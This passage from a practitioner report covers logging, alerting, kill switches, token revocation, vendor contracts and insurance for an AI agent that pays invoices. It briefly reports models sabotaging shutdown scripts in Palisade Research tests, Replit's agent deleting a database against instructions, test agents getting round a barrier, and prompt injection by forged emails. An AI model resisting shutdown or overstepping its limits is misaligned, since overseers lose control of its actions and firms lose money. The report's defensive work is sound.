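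The vendor could still change the log without the hash chain revealing it, by rewriting an old entry and recalculating all the later codes. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the store, and with an outside agent that operator is often the vendor, whose conduct may be in dispute. The firm can deal with this by having the vendor send each entry to the firm's own storage within minutes. Even a signed entry may have been wrong when the software wrote it, which is another reason to check the bank statement.

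Strong protection for logs may be hard to find in products. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. Speed is not much of an obstacle. In tests that Nian and colleagues describe, a system that checked each tool call and signed a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about one second per hour for an agent that handles 40 invoices an hour with three tool calls each.

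Privacy is a harder problem, because a log of full prompts contains copies of suppliers' emails, bank details and any password that someone pasted into the chat. A thief might prefer it to the mailbox. The software should remove credentials before it writes to the log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping labels and codes in the main log and the full text in a separate store, with encryption or tight access limits. A code made with a secret key can replace an account number. The same account always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that two payments went to one account without reading the number. If the code were made without a secret key, a thief could work out the number by trying every possibility.

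The short entries cost very little to store. If the invoice agent handled 25 invoices a day and wrote ten entries of about 512 bytes for each, it would produce less than 50 megabytes a year. Full prompts take far more space, and an agent that works from screenshots can fill hundreds of megabytes or more in a thousand steps.

Reading the logs probably costs more than keeping them. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that reviewers who can see every event still have to work out which ones matter for a particular conclusion. A good search by job number, supplier and account will save an investigator more time than extra detail in each entry.

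The firm should keep logs for longer than problems usually take to surface, and for any period the law requires. A supplier may not complain until an invoice is a month overdue, and a duplicate payment might not be found until the yearly audit. The firm could keep the short entries for years and delete most of the full text sooner. It should keep any text that the agent has saved to its memory for at least as long as the memory lasts, because that text can still influence payments.

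### Records for investigators and alerts for the people on duty

An investigator can take a week to study a complete record. A live alert needs only a few fields, but it has to arrive within seconds and reach someone who can stop the agent. A vendor may offer good records and no alerts, so the firm should ask about both.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general alert rules on recorded agent runs, such as requiring an approval before any payment or deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs overall, and 97.4% and 79.2% on banking tasks. The recordings rarely included approvals, so the payment rule flagged nearly every payment. At that rate, the invoice agent would set off about 20 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. If the live log recorded approvals, the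 firm could limit the alert to payments that lacked a required one.

Even an accurate alert may come too late for a person to act. In that study, a rule fired before the final harmful step in only about half of the successful attacks, and typically just one tool call before it. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. In that time, the invoice agent could pay out £3 million with no daily cap, or £20,000 with a cap on any 24-hour period. The software should hold a suspicious payment call while a person reviews it.

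ISACA recommends alerts for actions that go beyond what the firm approved, even when the credential is valid. In its example, an agent with permission to draft support replies also reads customers' purchase histories and billing records to improve its answers. For the invoice agent, useful alerts would cover changes to supplier records, the first use of any tool or shared folder, a sudden rise in refused calls, and payments with no job number.

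### How many organisations can audit their agents

In October 2026, Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections between systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems.

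The 70% covers any decision, including trivial ones, so it doesn't mean that most firms let agents pay bills without sign-off. The 49% is harder to interpret, because a well-run firm might fall short of "every action" over one minor agent, while some of those who said yes have probably never tried to trace a payment from end to end. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 21% have handed decisions to AI and can't fully audit what their agents do.

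Illumio benefits from worrying results, but the incidents in its survey suggest that the gap matters in practice. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval in the past year, and 24% said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. These figures include only incidents that somebody noticed, and firms with poor logs would have noticed fewer.

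### Logging questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the firm trace a payment back to a person and an instruction? | A finished test payment that the assessor follows back to the original request, using only the logs |
| Do entries identify both the agent and the person? | Payment-system entries for a job that a clerk started and a job that an email started |
| Does the job number survive every handover? | Matching entries from the vendor, each tool server and the payment system |
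| Do the logs include refusals, retries and approvals? | A test job with one of each, all of which appear in the right order |
| Who could alter the log? | Attempts to edit and delete entries with each of the agent's credentials, all of which fail, and a copy in the firm's own storage |
| What private text ends up in the log? | A fake password and an invented bank account in a test email, and a search of the logs for both |
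| Who may read the vendor's logs, and how fast can the firm get them? | A list of the roles with access at both companies, and a timed request on a Friday evening for one job's full record |
| How long does each part of the record last? | The retention settings, and the successful retrieval of an old test job |
| Does the log match what happened? | A day's bank statement compared with the log in both directions |
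| Do alerts reach someone who can act? | A planted change of bank details at a weekend, with the time until the software held it and the time until a person responded |

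## Switching an agent off quickly

Suppose an alert shows that the invoice agent has just changed a supplier's bank details without approval. The clerk on duty needs a kill switch, which is a way to stop the agent and withdraw its access immediately. Because the agent runs on the vendor's machines, uses another company's model and holds tokens for several systems, stopping it completely takes several actions, and no single company can do them all.

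### The parts of a kill switch

| Action | Who can do it for the invoice agent | What continues if nobody does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the running process | The vendor, or the firm if the vendor gives it a stop control | The tokens still work, and the next email may start a new job |
| Block new tool calls | The firm in its own systems, and the owner of each outside system | The agent can use any tool that nobody blocked |
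| Withdraw credentials | The firm's administrator, or the owner of the system that issued them | Some tokens work until they expire |
| Halt sub-agents and scheduled jobs | The vendor, although the firm can cut off the mailbox that starts new jobs | Payments already in the queue go out |
| Deal with half-finished work | The firm's accounts staff, with the bank | The agent creates more of it |

A firm can start by stopping the main process, but this may leave sub-agents running. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after the agent that started it changes its plan. VERA, one design in their survey, tracks which agent passed authority to which. When someone withdraws one link, a shared sub-agent keeps its access only if another authorised link still leads to it. This avoids disrupting unrelated work, but if an attacker may have hijacked the sub-agent, the firm should stop it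 completely.

The model provider can also refuse the vendor's requests, which stops the agent from choosing new steps. But the firm usually has no contract with the provider, and blocking the vendor's account would probably affect all the vendor's customers.

Some products sold as kill switches only block an agent's access to models. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, introduced one in November that does this through an AI gateway, a checkpoint for requests to models. The company called it a foundation for wider containment. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that controls on identities, applications and employees' devices were still in development. Such a gateway would do little about the invoice agent, because its model requests go from the vendor to the provider without passing through the firm. It also wouldn't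 stop a thief who had copied the agent's token and was using it without any model.

For the invoice agent, the firm could work in this order:

1. Block the agent's account at the payment system, which needs nobody outside the firm.
2. Hold all payments in the queue, and ask the bank to recall any that went to a wrong account.
3. Withdraw the agent's credentials for the mailbox, the supplier records and the purchase orders.
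4. Have the vendor stop the process, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs. The vendor should save the logs and the agent's memory before it deletes any virtual machine, since they may be the only record of the cause.
5. List every unfinished job and check each one by hand.

### If nobody at the vendor answers

The vendor may not answer its support line at seven on a Friday evening. It may also be dealing with an attack on its own systems, with hundreds of customers calling at once. Without the vendor's help, the firm can still complete every step on the list except the fourth.

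The agent would then keep running on the vendor's machines and requesting payments that the firm's systems refuse. It would also still have the emails and prices it had already read, and could send them out through any connection the vendor provides. The firm can protect its money without the vendor, but not data that has already left its systems, which is one more reason to limit what the agent reads.

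The third step also has to cover any static API keys and the purchase-order server's own token for the firm's accounts. The firm should keep a list of these connections somewhere staff can open without the vendor's help.

Automated trading poses a similar problem, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires stock exchanges and other trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so. A firm could make this kind of arrangement with its bank and its accounting software company. Each would need a phone number that someone answers at night and a way to confirm that the caller is authorized to suspend the agent, because otherwise a stranger could stop the firm's payments with a phone call.

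### Why the switch should be outside the model

A message that says "stop" might not stop an agent, even if sending one seems like the quickest way to do it. Written instructions didn't stop Replit's agent from deleting a database, and a stop message could fail in the same way. It might also disappear when the software condenses a long prompt.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to switch them off before they had finished a simple task. Some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These artificial tests give little idea of how often an agent that pays bills would do the same. In OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026, agents got around a barrier the same day it was rebuilt, though the tests weren't designed to measure resistance to shutdown.

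If the payment system rejects the agent's calls, the payments stop whether the model follows an instruction to stop, misinterprets it or tries to continue, so a firm doesn't need to settle how likely the agent is to resist being switched off. The agent's credentials must not allow it to change the switch, and the software that checks the switch should run where the agent can't edit it.

*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests four such controls: a hard stop from outside the agent, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. Hemingway recommends that they "fail closed", meaning the agent stops if the software can't find out whether the switch is on. A fault in the switch then also stops the agent. This does little harm if the agent pays invoices due in 30 days, but failing closed would be a bad choice for an agent whose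 work can't wait.

### How long a stop takes

The time between the first wrong action and the last has three parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + time for the withdrawal to take effect

Detection ends when an alert reaches someone who can act, and decision ends when that person orders the stop. Carrying out the stop can then take as long as an issued token remains valid, if the connected system accepts the token until it expires.

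The table shows this calculation for an invoice agent that makes 40 payments an hour of £5,000 each. In the slow case, the tokens last an hour and the clerk has to find a manager. In the fast case, the tokens last five minutes and the clerk may stop the agent without asking.

| | Slow stop | Fast stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Withdrawal takes effect | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
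| Stopping time | 75 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Payments before the agent stops | 50 | 8 |
| Most it can pay out with no cap | £250,000 | £40,000 |
| Most it can pay out with a £20,000 daily cap | £20,000 | £20,000 |

The daily cap takes effect first in both cases. The agent reaches it in six minutes, one minute after detection and before anyone has made a decision. A contributor to SC Media argues more generally that revocation comes too late for agents that act quickly, so firms should limit agents' privileges from the start. The calculations here support that argument for large payments.

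A fast stop still matters when the payments are smaller. If the faulty agent pays invoices of £700 each, it can send out £5,600 in 12 minutes. In the slow case, it reaches the cap after about 42 minutes, having made 28 payments totalling £19,600. The cap doesn't limit how many emails the agent reads or how many bank details it changes.

An hour-long token can keep working for at most 60 minutes after the firm withdraws access. If the firm withdraws access at a random point in the token's life, about 30 minutes remain on average, which would reduce the uncapped loss in the slow case to about £150,000.

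Detecting the problem is often the slowest part of switching an agent off. At AISI, staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had taken unsanctioned actions over about three days. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't have helped much.

The decision is probably the easiest part to shorten. At 25 invoices a day, an unnecessary one-hour stop would delay three or four of them by an hour, while a ten-minute wait for a manager could cost more than £30,000 without the cap. Any clerk in accounts payable should be able to stop the agent, and nobody should get into trouble for a false alarm. Only a named person who has seen evidence of what went wrong should be able to restart it.

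### Withdrawing a token

Many systems check an access token by verifying its digital signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorisation server that issued it. This is quick and works even when the server is down, but a token that the firm has withdrawn still passes the check until it expires. A firm can shorten or remove that delay in four ways.

Shorter-lived access tokens let an administrator cut off an agent sooner. If they last five minutes instead of 60, the agent's last token expires within five minutes of the administrator revoking its refresh token. The OAuth standard for revocation requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so pressing "revoke" may not cancel both.

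At each call, the connected system can send the token to the authorisation server and go ahead only if the server confirms that the token is still active. Revocation then takes effect from the next call. The extra traffic is trivial at 40 payments an hour, but a busier system may save each answer for a few minutes, which can delay revocation by that long. The firm also has to decide what happens when the authorisation server is down. For payments, the system should refuse the call.

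When an administrator disables the agent's identity, the identity system can send a signed notice to every connected system that has subscribed, and each one then ends the agent's access. One action could therefore cut the agent off from the mailbox, the order system and the payment system within seconds. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains several login standards, publishes a standard for these notices called the Shared Signals Framework. However, a system that doesn't support the standard, or doesn't act on the notice, will keep accepting the agent's token, so short token lifetimes are still a useful backstop.

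Finally, the firm can block the agent's account directly in the payment system, even if its tokens are still valid. For the invoice agent, this is the simplest method and the one to have ready first. It works well only if the agent has its own account.

### Half-finished work

A payment that passed its checks before the agent was switched off may still be waiting to go out. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that is approved and queued before the agent's trading limit falls. Software that treats everything in the queue as approved will send the order anyway.

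In Shajari's design, every approval carries a version number that goes out of date when the agent's authority changes. A final check before an order reaches the market rejects any outdated approval, and the order then needs a new one. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker, but the firm can apply the same idea without new technology. If the firm holds the agent's payments until four o'clock, the payment system should check at four whether the agent still has permission to make them. Otherwise, payments the agent set up in the morning could still go out at four, even if a clerk disabled the agent at eleven.

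A sudden stop can also cut the connection before the agent receives the bank's confirmation of a payment. The agent's records then list the invoice as unpaid, and a clerk may pay it again by hand. Staff need to compare the unfinished list with the bank's records before paying any invoice on it. The payment system's check for duplicate invoice numbers should apply to payments made by staff as well as those made by the agent.

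Supplier records need the same care. If the agent changed a supplier's bank details shortly before the stop, the new details will still be there when the clerks take over, and the next payment could go to a thief. The firm should restore the old details, or phone the supplier to check the new ones, before it releases any payment to a changed account.

### Stopping part of the agent

A complete stop is the right choice when staff don't know what is wrong or suspect that someone has stolen a credential. If they know which part is faulty, they can often switch off only that part. For example, if the web search tool returns misleading pages, the firm can disable it and let the agent continue with approved suppliers. In read-only mode, the agent can still match invoices to orders and produce a report, but all its write actions fail.

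Shajari describes a trading agent that can trade by itself, trade within smaller limits, trade only with human approval, or only make recommendations, depending on market conditions. The firm could restrict the invoice agent in similar steps, first capping payments at £5,000 a day, then requiring a clerk's approval for every payment, then letting the agent only suggest payments. The firm needs to set up these modes in advance, because an administrator removing permissions one at a time under pressure may miss an important one.

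Switching an agent to read-only mode is only a partial stop. It leaves the agent's access to email in place, which may be enough for an attacker who controls the agent. Someone also has to diagnose the fault before choosing what to switch off, which slows the decision. It seems better to stop everything first, then restore read access once staff are confident that only the payments were at fault.

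### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-documented example of a slow stop involved an ordinary trading program, not AI. On 1 August 2012, a system at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

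A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an unrelated change in 2005 had disabled the count it relied on. When 212 small orders reached the server on 1 August, it kept sending new orders for each of them, which led to more than 4 million trades.

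Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Senior staff noticed large positions building up when trading began at 9:30, so Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes working out the cause while the system stayed connected to the market.

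One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started running on those servers too.

The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but nothing similar on the system that sent the orders.

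The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm with an invoice agent could write that guidance on one page. For example, it could say that anyone who sees an unapproved change of bank details, or two payments for one invoice, should disconnect the agent from the payment system before looking for the cause. Nobody should install a fix while the agent can still make payments.

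Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

### What trading rules require

That rule, already in force when Knight's system failed, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set financial limits before they reach the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker may use another company's technology for this, but must keep direct and exclusive control over it and may not rely merely on the provider's assurances. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that some brokers still use vendors' controls without adequate checks or without understanding how the controls work.

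FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests that firms be able to disable a trading algorithm quickly and in as few steps as possible. The notice is guidance, not a rule, and sets no fixed time limit.

European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires "kill functionality", which it defines as the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could cancel everything but not one faulty program's orders. The regulation also covers several other parts of a stop:

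- Systems must raise real-time alerts within five seconds of the event.
- After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.
- Firms must test how staff can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.
- A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind.

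A firm asked the European markets regulator whether it had to connect all its systems so that one button could cancel every order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says a combination of switches and procedures is acceptable, as long as a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. That is a good standard for an AI agent too. The clerk should have to decide only once, and everyone who has to act on the decision should already know what to do.

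These rules apply to trading firms, not to a business that pays its suppliers. Traders can also cancel an order that nobody has accepted yet, but a completed bank payment may be impossible to recover. The firm with the invoice agent therefore gains more from holding payments in a queue, where it can still cancel them.

The rule on repeated executions is probably the easiest to copy. The payment system could suspend the agent after three refused payments in ten minutes, or after a second payment to an account that changed that day. With a fixed rule like this, the system doesn't have to wait for someone to decide. The rule will sometimes suspend the agent for no good reason, and someone will have to look at what happened and switch the agent back on.

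### Manual fallback and drills

McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that shutting down AI systems could disrupt day-to-day operations and that organisations need a plan for it. If the invoice agent is shut down, the plan is for clerks to pay the bills. At ten minutes per invoice, 25 invoices a day would take just over four hours, which one person could manage for a week. Replacing an agent that handled 25 invoices an hour would take a whole team, which the firm may no longer employ.

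When the agent is switched off, the clerks who take over need working logins, a current list of unpaid invoices and some recent practice. The firm tends to lose all three once the agent is doing the work, because people change jobs, it cancels software licences it no longer seems to need, and after a year the remaining clerks may have forgotten how to handle a disputed bill. Having clerks process one day's invoices by hand every few months would keep the fallback usable and give the firm human results to compare with the agent's.

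A working fallback also makes it easier to decide to stop an agent. A manager who knows that stopping it means no supplier gets paid for a week will wait for more evidence while the agent keeps running.

The European Commission requires trading firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year. An agent probably needs drills more often, because its connections, sub-agents and model can change within a few months. The firm could run a drill before the agent goes live, every quarter, and whenever the agent gets a new tool or the vendor changes the staff who handle emergencies.

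In a useful drill, someone plants a fault, such as an unapproved change to an invented supplier's bank details, without warning the people on duty. The timer starts when the fault occurs and stops when the firm's systems reject the agent's next call. Stopping it when the clerk presses the kill switch would leave out the time the agent's access token keeps working afterwards. At least one drill should take place on a Friday evening, and in at least one the staff should act as if the vendor has disappeared.

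The firm should run its first drills in the test environment, where a mistake can't delay real payments. But a live token might last an hour when a test token lasts five minutes, so the firm also needs to try the switch on the live agent at a quiet time.

### How many firms can stop an agent

The most direct evidence is a survey by the vendor NewCore, reported in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026). The survey platform Gather questioned 214 leaders in November 2026, and two in three couldn't cut off an agent in a single step. At most of the companies, agents can sign in with the credentials of the person they work for. Most also use at least three sign-in methods, so the same agent may appear under different identities in different systems.

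Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a single-step cut-off. The survey can't show that naming owners caused the difference, and well-run companies may do both. NewCore's chief executive argues that the owner's name belongs on the agent's record in the identity system, because staff can disable that record in one action and see whom to call. The advice is sensible and naming an owner takes almost no effort, although NewCore has something to sell.

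The two-thirds of companies that lack a single-step cut-off may still be able to stop their agents. A company that needs three quick steps, for example, would be counted among them but could still meet ESMA's standard of a single decision. It may be more worrying that most of the leaders who were confident they could list every agent had found one in the past year that security staff hadn't approved or didn't know about. A company can't include an agent in a drill if it doesn't know the agent exists.

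Speed also varies widely. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), another vendor survey, 26% of organisations on average could revoke an agent's access in minutes, compared with 50% of those Okta classed as advanced.

A widely quoted figure about banks, 72%, needs more caution because it is the sum of two different answers to a survey question. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April and asked in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Kill-switch protocols got 34.35% of the answers and regulatory reporting of AI failures got 37.83%.

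Because the question asked for the weakest area, a bank with an excellent kill switch and slightly better arrangements elsewhere would still count towards the 34%. The survey also covered AI models in general, not just agents. Wolters Kluwer's (2026) press release of 28 May nevertheless described those respondents as saying that the protocols "aren't in place". CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's blog post, went further, saying that nearly three in four banks weren't confident they could shut down a faulty model or tell a regulator what had gone wrong. Neither question was in the survey. The results show that many bankers see stopping a model as a weak point, but not how many banks would fail to do it.

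### Disablement questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who can stop the agent, and who can restart it? | Two lists of names, with cover for nights, weekends and holidays |
| What has to happen for a complete stop? | A one-page list of actions, with the person or company responsible for each and a current telephone number |
| Can the firm stop payments without the vendor? | A drill in which nobody contacts the vendor and the payment system refuses the agent's next call |
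| How long does a stop take? | Separate times for detection, decision and withdrawal, measured from a planted fault to the first refused call |
| Does revoking access cancel tokens already issued? | A copy of a test token, used every minute after revocation until each system refuses it |
| Do sub-agents and scheduled jobs stop too? | A stop during a job with several sub-agents, and a new email that fails to start another job |
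| What happens to payments in the queue? | A test payment that passes its checks before the stop and doesn't go out afterwards |
| Can the agent change or ignore the switch? | Attempts to alter the switch with each of the agent's credentials, all of which fail, and a stop that works while the agent is in the middle of a task |
| Can the firm switch off one tool or all write actions? | A test in read-only mode, in which the agent reads an order but can't pay an invoice or edit a supplier record |
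| Can staff do the work by hand? | A day's invoices that clerks processed without the agent, with the hours it took |
| When did the firm last practise? | A dated drill report that lists what failed and who fixed it |

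## Contract terms, vendor evidence and what regulators expect

The firm can test most controls on its own systems, but only the vendor can stop its sub-agents, hand over its records of a job or warn that the model is about to change. Before signing, the firm needs evidence that the vendor can do these things and contract terms that require it to.

### Audit reports and certificates

Software companies usually offer a SOC 2 audit report. An auditor checks the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type 2 report is the one to ask for because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

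For the invoice agent, a Type 2 report could show that the vendor removed former employees' access to the token database on time all year, but not whether a forged email can make the agent change a supplier's bank details. Processing integrity comes closest to covering this, because it concerns whether a system's work is complete, accurate and authorised, but a vendor can leave it out of the report.

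An assessor short of time can start with the system description, which shows whether the audit covered the agent or only an older product. The auditor may also have "carved out" the model provider, which means nobody tested that company's controls for this report. The report usually lists, near the end, the controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate, such as removing leavers' accounts. If the firm doesn't operate them, it can't rely on the auditor's opinion.

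ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how a company manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certification body normally does a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between. The certificate covers the company's management practices, so a certified vendor can still sell an agent that fails a test with hostile emails. The certificate is more useful for identifying documents the firm can request. A certified vendor should have a written procedure for changing models and a record of the last time it followed that procedure.

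Certificates for agents themselves are newer. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a review of the vendor's policies with regular adversarial tests of the agent. That is closer to what a buyer needs, although the tests can't cover the tools and permissions that each customer adds. The company also works on insurance for agents, so it would lose money by certifying bad ones, but it gains from certifying many. The standard is too new for loss data to show whether certified agents do less harm.

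### Red-team results and demonstrations

A red-team report describes what happened when testers attacked the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and tests only partly reproduce live conditions. A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence of a weakness than a failed attack is of safety. A report that lists six findings and when each was fixed should reassure a buyer more than one with no findings, because testers who found nothing may have had a narrow brief or little time.

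The firm learns much more from a live demonstration if it brings its own invoices, because a demonstration with invoices the vendor chose shows only that the agent can do the job once. The firm could supply 20 old invoices, two of them forged, cut off the agent's access to the order system halfway through, and ask for the complete log at the end. It is better evidence if the payment system blocks a payment than if the model declines to request it, because the model might still request it next time.

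Vendors and buyers could share some of this work. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026) proposes standardised evidence packages for US banks to cut repetitive requests and spread the cost of an assessment over many customers. Such packages would suit audit reports and sandbox tests, which are much the same for every customer. But they can't cover the permissions that a particular bank's administrator gave the agent, and for an agent that pays bills, those permissions determine most of the possible loss.

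### Notice of changes

Most software contracts let the vendor update the product at any time. This is a problem for agents because test results apply only to the version tested. The firm could ask for 30 days' notice before a new model handles its payments, with both versions available in the test environment throughout. Urgent security fixes need an exception. The vendor could give same-day notice of these, and the firm could switch the agent to read-only until it has rerun its tests.

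The clause should list the changes that require notice, such as a new model version, new standing instructions, a new tool or a new memory feature. A clause that covers only "material changes" can lead to a dispute, because a vendor may in good faith consider a two-line edit to the instructions trivial. The vendor should also commit to a fixed, dated version of the model. Model providers often offer a general name that always points to the latest version, and if the vendor uses it, the model can change without any action by the vendor.

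If the model provider promises a vendor only two weeks' notice, the vendor can't reliably keep its own promise of 30 days. The firm should therefore ask what notice period the vendor's contract with the provider contains.

### Suppliers further down the chain

The contract should name every company that handles the firm's data or runs part of the agent, and describe what each one receives. For the invoice agent, these companies include the model provider, the hosting company, the search company and the operator of the purchase-order server. The vendor should have to notify the firm before adding another company, and the firm should be able to end the contract without penalty if it objects.

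A bank will rarely be able to inspect its vendor's subcontractors itself. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) records that banks want clarity on how far they must directly supervise such "Nth parties". This is a fair request, because a small bank has no practical way to audit a large model provider. The bank can instead require the vendor to pass its main obligations down the chain of subcontractors and to answer for their failures as if they were its own.

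### Incidents and records

A standard incident clause covers unauthorised access to data. In the £4,600 fraud, nobody broke into the vendor's systems and the agent used a valid token, so the vendor might have no duty to report the fraud, even if it had seen the same trick work at ten other customers. The definition of an incident should include wrong or unapproved actions, successful prompt injections, stolen credentials and leaks between customers.

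The firm should ask for notice within 24 hours of the vendor reasonably suspecting an incident. If the deadline runs only from confirmation, the vendor can investigate for weeks before telling anyone. In the Drift thefts, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen tokens three days before Cloudflare learned that it was a victim.

The firm also needs a right to the full record of any job within a few hours of asking, including during a dispute and for an agreed period after the contract ends. Otherwise, the vendor could delete the records on its normal schedule while the two sides are still arguing about who caused a wrong payment.

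### Suspension and exit

The contract should let the firm suspend the agent at any time, for any reason, without paying a penalty or breaching a minimum-use commitment. The vendor should have to stop the process and its sub-agents within a set time, perhaps 15 minutes, day or night, and restart them only when a named person at the firm asks. Vendors usually want the right to suspend customers too, for example over unpaid fees. The firm can accept this if it gets notice where possible and can still export its logs.

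When the contract ends, the firm and the vendor could close the connection in this order:

1. The firm exports the logs, the standing instructions and a list of unfinished jobs.
2. It withdraws the agent's credentials in its own systems and replaces any static keys the vendor held.
3. It checks that the old keys and a test call from the agent both fail.
4. The vendor deletes its copies of the credentials, the agent's memory and any indexes built from the firm's documents, and has its subcontractors do the same.
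5. The vendor confirms in writing what it deleted and when the remaining backups will expire.

The firm should revoke the credentials before the vendor deletes its copies, because the firm can't check the deletion. A copy might survive in a backup for months, but it is useless once the firm's systems reject it.

### Who pays for a wrong payment

Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the invoice agent costs £24,000 a year and a fault makes it send a wrong payment of £5,000 every 90 seconds. The fifth payment, after seven and a half minutes, would take the loss above the cap. With a limit of £20,000 in any 24 hours, a fault that ran from Friday evening to Monday morning could still cost £60,000. Even if the vendor accepted all the blame, the cap would leave the firm £36,000 short.

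Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, and the two sides may disagree about which losses are indirect. The firm should ensure the contract lists misdirected payments and the cost of recovering them as direct losses. It could also ask for a higher cap for stolen credentials, changes made without notice and failure to stop the agent when told to, since these are all within the vendor's control. A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay for a loss that happened because the firm's administrator gave the agent access it didn't need.

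Liability for prompt injection is harder to allocate, because the vendor chose the model and its defences but the firm connected the agent to a mailbox that strangers can write to. One compromise is for the vendor to pay if the logs show that it left out a protection the contract requires.

A higher cap helps only if the vendor can pay the claims. If a bad model update cost each of the vendor's 500 customers £20,000 on one day, the claims would total £10 million. That is ten months of the vendor's revenue at £24,000 per customer a year, and a small company might go bankrupt before it paid. The firm should ask how much insurance the vendor has and whether the policy covers what its agents do.

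Insurers have become more careful about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps in cover. The percentage is so high partly because there were few such cases in 2021, and it includes disputes unrelated to agents.

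For the invoice agent, the insurance gap that matters may be in older policy wording. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain claims such as defamation, so a firm would usually turn to its crime or cyber policy after a wrong payment. A crime policy might cover the loss when a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money, but an insurer could dispute whether software counts as an employee. Before the agent goes live, the firm can describe the £4,600 fraud to its broker and get a written answer on whether it would be covered.

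### Losing the vendor overnight

A vendor can become insolvent, lose its model provider or drop the product after being acquired. The firm's clerks can pay the bills for a while, but they need the list of unfinished jobs and the latest supplier records, which the vendor may hold. A weekly export to the firm's own storage would give them a copy even if nobody at the vendor can respond.

Some buyers put a copy of a vendor's source code in escrow, where an independent company holds it and releases it if the vendor fails. Escrow helps less with an agent, because the code may be useless without an account at the model provider, and the buyer would need engineers who understand it. For an invoice agent, it is probably cheaper to have clerks take over while the buyer looks for another vendor.

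The firm also has to deal with the token database of a vendor that becomes insolvent. There may be nobody left to patch the servers, and the firm may not know who controls them. On the day it learns of the insolvency, and before discussing refunds, the firm should revoke every credential the vendor holds.

If the model provider fails but the vendor does not, the vendor may be able to switch models. The firm should then treat the agent as a new version and test it again. A vendor that keeps a second model ready, with recent test results, can recover much faster than one that has only promised to find a replacement.

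### US banking guidance

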